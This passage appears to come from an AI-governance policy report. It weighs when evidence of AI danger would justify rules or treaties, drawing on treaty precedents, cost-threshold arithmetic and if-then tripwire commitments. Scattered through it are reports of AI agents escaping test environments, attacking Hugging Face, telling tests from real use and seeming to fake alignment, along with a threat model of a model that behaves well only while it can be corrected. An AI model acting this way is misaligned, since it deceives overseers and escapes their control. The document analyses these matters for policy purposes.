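| Thierer | Probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic harm | Stated, but not for treaties | Partly; he sets no threshold | Not if "immediate" means about to happen | Yes | Loosely |
| Londoño | Agents escape even from well-built test environments | Implied | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
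| Andreessen | A testable claim of danger, and a way to recognise the danger zone | Implied | The tests are; the danger zone isn't | Yes | Partly met | No |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Evidence that a model adds to existing risks | Close to stated, for domestic law | Yes | Yes | Yes | No; it names no test result |
| Cowen | A published model of how AI causes extinction | Implied | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, given his view of forecasting | No |
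| Cowen | Markets that price in a catastrophe | Implied | Yes, but hard to interpret | Perhaps by only weeks | Yes | No |
| Ball | AI-run companies outcompete human ones | Stated, with no rule attached | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes | No |
| Buterin, to build a switch | Liability looks too weak | Stated | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes, on his own judgment |
| Buterin, to use the switch | Warning signs from nearly superintelligent AI | Stated | Partly | Yes, if the switch exists | Yes | Yes |
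| Erdil | The public understands the stakes | Implied | Partly, through polls | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Frazier | A clear market failure | Close to stated, for domestic rules | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| McBride and Thierer | Inspections that catch cheating without exposing secrets | Implied | Yes | Yes | Unproven | No |
| Koonin | Better tools for predicting what a model will do | Implied | Partly | Yes | Unproven | No |
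| Verdon | A rule that doesn't concentrate control of AI | Implied | Mostly | Yes | For light rules | No |
| Akintola and Greenhut | A neutral, competent regulator | Implied | Partly, through a pilot | Yes | Only if a pilot counts as proof | No |

Most of these authors want evidence that AI can do great harm before they accept a rule. McBride, Thierer and Koonin also ask whether a rule would work, while Akintola and Greenhut distrust whoever would make it. Verdon objects on both grounds, since he cares what a rule does and who ends up with the power.

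Governments could meet the conditions about rules and rule-makers early by paying for inspection tools and trial regulators. Meeting the conditions about danger early depends more on luck or good experiments.

Commitment is the weakest column. Only Buterin ties his condition to an international rule.

### How long treaties take

Evidence comes early enough for a new treaty only if

G > N + F

where G is the gap between the evidence and the damage, N is the time governments need to negotiate, and F is the time from then until the agreement comes into force. Four past agreements give a rough idea of N + F. The starting dates are partly a matter of judgment, because diplomats often talk for years before they negotiate a text.

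| Agreement | Negotiations began | Adopted or opened for signature | In force | N + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | About 2 years |
| Protocol on blinding lasers | January 1995 | October 1995 | July 1998 | About 3½ years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | About 4½ years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | About 17 years |

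If governments opened talks on an AI treaty in December 2026 and moved as fast as they did on ozone, the treaty would come into force in January 2029. The period in which Amodei forecast a possible disaster ends in September 2027, and the period in which Erdil sees a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion would end just as the treaty took effect. At the pace of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty would not come into force until the 2040s.

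Governments agreed on the ozone treaty quickly partly because they had prepared. In 1973 two chemists, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, began to wonder what chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, did in the atmosphere. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which ADST, an archive of American diplomatic history, describes as a simple framework with very little in it about emissions. When the British Antarctic Survey published its discovery of severe ozone loss two months later, diplomats already had a forum for discussing it.

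Governments also acted before the science was complete. *Montreal Protocol*, an encyclopedia article, explains that they turned from asking for research to regulating while people still disagreed about whether the ozone hole was natural. Industry wanted to wait, and *This Day in History* quotes a DuPont spokesman who said in 1986 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation".

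A catastrophe doesn't guarantee a faster treaty. The world saw what nuclear weapons do in August 1945, but nobody formally raised their spread at the UN General Assembly until 1959, according to To Vima, a Greek newspaper. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* records that the United States and the Soviet Union introduced identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1967. The treaty took another two and a half years to come into force, and China and France didn't join until 1992. A full ban on chemical weapons took even longer. Armies used gas on a large scale in 1915, and a 1925 agreement banned its use in war, but a full ban with inspections didn't take effect until 1997.

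Governments can sometimes move much faster when most of the work is already done. American, British and Soviet negotiators had been arguing about test bans since 1958. In July 1963 they needed less than two weeks to finish a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and it came into force that October.

### A ban before the first use

Blinding lasers are the best precedent for agreeing on a ban before the harm occurs. Sweden first proposed one in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) gives an account from inside the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) of the long campaign that followed. When Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue at a Red Cross conference in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction.

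The ICRC responded by holding four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to study what the lasers did to the eye, whether manufacturers were likely to make them and whether the law already forbade them. Some states argued that it was better to be blinded than killed, so one meeting compared blindness with other battlefield injuries. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a new protocol and only the American delegation opposed having one at all.

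In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered a portable laser at an arms fair, with a sales leaflet advertising its ability to injure enemy soldiers' eyes. The US Army was about to get a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck writes that these developments ended much of the indifference. A Human Rights Watch report and letters from members of Congress put more pressure on the US government, which changed its position on 1 September. The conference adopted the protocol six weeks later. This was the first time since 1868 that governments had banned a weapon before anyone used it on a battlefield.

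The Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998) dates the ban's legal start to 30 July 1998, but the US Army had received orders in October 1995 to end its laser programme. The date a treaty enters into force matters less when the main powers start to comply early.

This is good evidence that governments can be persuaded to act on a product before it hurts anyone. AI is a harder case, though. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, notes that blinding lasers had limited military value, so armies gave up little. The protocol also doesn't ban production, and much of the dispute over AI is about production. Ten states wanted a production ban, but four objected that it would need verification and that they had no time to negotiate it.

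### What probability of damage justifies a rule

A rule can arrive in time and still cost more than it is worth. Let p be the probability of serious damage in a given year, L the loss if it happens, s the share of that loss the rule prevents on average, and C the rule's yearly cost, including any benefits of AI that it delays. The rule is worth adopting when

p × L × s > C

The threshold probability is therefore

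p* = C / (L × s)

For a sense of scale, Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) cites an estimate that COVID-19 reduced economic output by $13.8 trillion. Suppose an AI disaster would cost about as much, $14 trillion. The other inputs in this table are invented:

| Illustrative rule | Yearly cost | Share of loss prevented | Threshold probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
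| Joint testing, well verified | $70 billion | 25% | 2% |
| Joint testing, easy to evade | $70 billion | 5% | 10% |
| Binding limit | $700 billion | 50% | 10% |
| Ban | $2.8 trillion | 80% | 25% |

Bad verification raises the threshold for joint testing as much as a fivefold increase in the rule's cost would. The formula also helps explain why different skeptics need different evidence. Andreessen and Cowen mostly dispute p, and Koonin expects s to be small. Akintola and Verdon think C is larger than it looks because it includes whatever a government might do with its new power.

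If the disaster could kill everyone, L becomes so large that almost any rule passes, which is a reason to be suspicious of the calculation. But people already pay to reduce some very small risks. In 2023 CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* noted that NASA had been spending $150 million a year to find and track large asteroids. If that work prevented half of a $14 trillion loss, it would be worth the money even if the yearly risk were only 1 in 47,000.

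False alarms change the answer. Suppose the true risk is 1 per cent a year, so permanent joint testing isn't worth its cost even when well verified. Evaluators, however, have a warning sign that appears in 90 per cent of the years when damage is coming and in 10 per cent of the years when it isn't. After the sign appears, the chance of damage is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8.3%

That is well above 2 per cent, so governments should start testing whenever they see the sign, even though 11 out of 12 alarms will be false. On average, this policy would cost about $8 billion a year and prevent about $32 billion in losses. Permanent testing would cost $70 billion a year and prevent $35 billion.

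If the sign also appeared in half of the safe years, the chance of damage after an alarm would be only 1.8 per cent, and governments should ignore the alarm. Heavier rules need more reliable signs, since even an 8.3 per cent chance of damage wouldn't justify the binding limit in the table. False alarms also reduce trust. If a few of them led countries to take the next alarm half as seriously, the share of the loss prevented might fall from 25 to 12.5 per cent, which would double the chance of damage needed to justify testing.

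### The case for waiting

Skeptics have good reason to worry about false alarms. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, an Abundance Institute primer, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) use "technopanic" to mean an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. They accept that AI can pose real threats, but object that frightening language crowds out careful discussion and pushes policymakers towards strict rules that stop useful inventions. They consider it a telltale sign of panic when a writer ignores the tradeoffs.

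AI has already had false alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and GPT-2 now looks harmless. In biology, leading scientists called in 1974 for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Their worst fears didn't come true, and by 1982 regulators had approved insulin made by modified bacteria.

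The DNA alarm did little harm because the scientists lifted the halt within a year and regulators relaxed the safety rules as they learned more. A list of mistaken alarms is also weak evidence of how often alarms are mistaken. Public-health experts warned about lead in petrol in 1925, but the United States didn't finish removing it from ordinary road fuel until 1996.

Rules can also stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone to walk with a red flag ahead of a self-propelled road vehicle. Parliament was thinking of heavy steam engines. It later dropped the flag, but someone still had to walk ahead of even a light motor car until 1896. Winter and Bullock give a newer example, the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023,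 so fixing a bad law can take a long time. Fixing a treaty also requires the consent of other countries.

Waiting can improve a rule, too. The laser negotiators knew that armies used other lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and they worded the protocol to protect those uses. Diplomats writing in 1973 might have banned too much, or the wrong thing. Developers find out from each new generation of AI models which failures are common and which safeguards work, provided the failures stay small enough to learn from.

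### The price of waiting

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma about controlling technology. Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know which changes it needs. By the time they see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Town planners in 1905 could hardly have foreseen suburbs where people need a car. The problem is now obvious, but rebuilding those suburbs would take generations. Using Buterin's switch would likewise become more disruptive as more came to depend on AI.

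The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a related "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report puts more weight on how slowly the evidence arrives than on how expensive change becomes, which was Collingridge's concern. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, but major laws usually take years. Companies keep much of what they know about their models private. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so evaluators may miss a dangerous ability before release.

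Their own report shows how quickly evidence can become outdated. Prepared with help from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries, it covers research published before December 2025. In February 2026, it concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control in a way that left no clear path to regaining it. Five months later, in July, hundreds of agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. The report's conclusion may still have been true then, since Hugging Face contained the intrusion.

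Winter and Bullock try to get around the dilemma by separating preparation from regulation. They would avoid strict rules for now but spend almost without limit on governments' ability to regulate well later, by collecting information from AI companies, protecting whistleblowers, testing models and hiring experts. Some of these measures might barely burden companies. Winter and Bullock write that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months.

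Some of this preparation is already international. American and British agencies have tested models together before release, which is useful practice for future joint testing, though the two countries trust each other far more than the United States and China do.

Winter and Bullock take seriously the objection that a regulator with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They want elected officials to supervise the agencies, and they deliberately leave broader emergency powers out of their plan because governments could abuse them. This should make the plan easier for libertarians to accept, but it also means that a government could see a disaster coming and still have to pass a law or negotiate a treaty before it could do much.

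### Whether small harms warn of large ones

Small accidents are useful warnings when they have the same causes as large ones. Airlines investigate near misses because a fault that almost causes a crash may later cause one. Amodei treats the Hugging Face intrusion as this kind of warning.

Earthquakes are a good example of how much we can learn from such warnings. In a typical region, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude. Seismologists can therefore use the many small ones to estimate how often a large one will happen, though not when. Suppose AI incidents became ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in damage. If 100 incidents a year did about $1 million of damage each, a $1 billion incident would happen about once a decade. Nobody has enough data to know whether AI incidents follow such a pattern.

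Some dangers may not cause minor harm before they cause serious harm. The first successful attack with an engineered virus could cause a pandemic. A model that behaves well only while people can still correct it would have an excellent safety record until people lost that ability.

People also get used to warnings. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests what someone in 2020 might have listed as grounds for a pause, such as a model that seems to deceive people or pretends to be aligned. Models have since done such things, or come close, and development has continued. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio says that a number of concerns were "only theoretical until this year". A skeptic can reply that these were poor warning signs because they appeared without a disaster.

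### Agreeing now on what would trigger a rule

An if-then commitment is a rule that people agree on now but takes effect only when a named sign, or "tripwire", appears. In the Carnegie Endowment's main example, the tripwire is a model that could guide a novice through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The threshold might be a better than 10 per cent chance of success for a novice with a college education, $50,000 and six months. The developer could then release the model only if determined users reliably failed to get such help from it, and would have to store it where terrorists were very unlikely to obtain it. A developer that couldn't do both would not be allowed to release or keep the model.

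Nobody can run the ideal test, because it would require people to build the weapon. Evaluators could instead ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work with a harmless microbe, or check whether a model answers technical questions as well as an expert. These tasks are easier than making a weapon, so a model that fails them probably hasn't come close to the tripwire, but passing doesn't prove that it has reached it. The commitment can allow for this by taking effect when tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

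Both sides have a reason to accept such a bargain. People who expect the danger soon also expect the safeguards soon, while those who think the danger will never come expect to pay for little more than the tests. Weapons advice is one possible trigger, and *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six.

AI companies have already tried if-then commitments. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and these commitments are a key part of such frameworks. That year several developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models had reached a dangerous threshold. They still released the models, which should reassure anyone who fears that every warning will lead to a ban. But the companies chose their own thresholds. The Carnegie Endowment paper predicts that voluntary commitments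 will eventually fail under commercial pressure, and suggests that early ones include an escape clause in case a less careful developer is about to build a more capable model.

*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* applies the idea to states, arguing that once the most powerful nations had signed, each would have an interest in checking the others. If a treaty is already in force when the sign appears, G only has to exceed the time needed to confirm the sign and apply the limits, rather than N + F. That might be two months instead of two years. Similarly, parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without another round of ratification.

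Governments would still have to define the trigger, and experts might find any workable definition crude. The laser negotiators had this problem when they defined "blindness". A specialist told them that the usual measure, how sharply a person sees, suited cataracts better than laser injuries, which destroy parts of the retina. Some delegations insisted on a numerical threshold anyway, so that everyone could tell whether a state had broken the rule. The final text combined a threshold with a description of serious, permanent loss of sight.

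A government could also avoid the trigger by testing badly or not testing at all. The treaty would therefore have to set a schedule of tests and count a missed test as a warning. It would also have to specify who decides whether the sign has appeared. If every party had a veto, the country whose model was in question would probably use it. The treaty could instead let either side start a 60-day pause on its own evidence. That would make false alarms more likely, but each would last only about a sixth as long as a year-long halt.

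A conditional limit needs the same inspectors as an unconditional one, and they would have to be ready before the sign appeared, so Koonin's objection would remain. Someone who doubts only the danger has much less reason to refuse such a limit. If they are right, the sign will probably never appear, and the treaty will have led to little more than inspections and a few false alarms.
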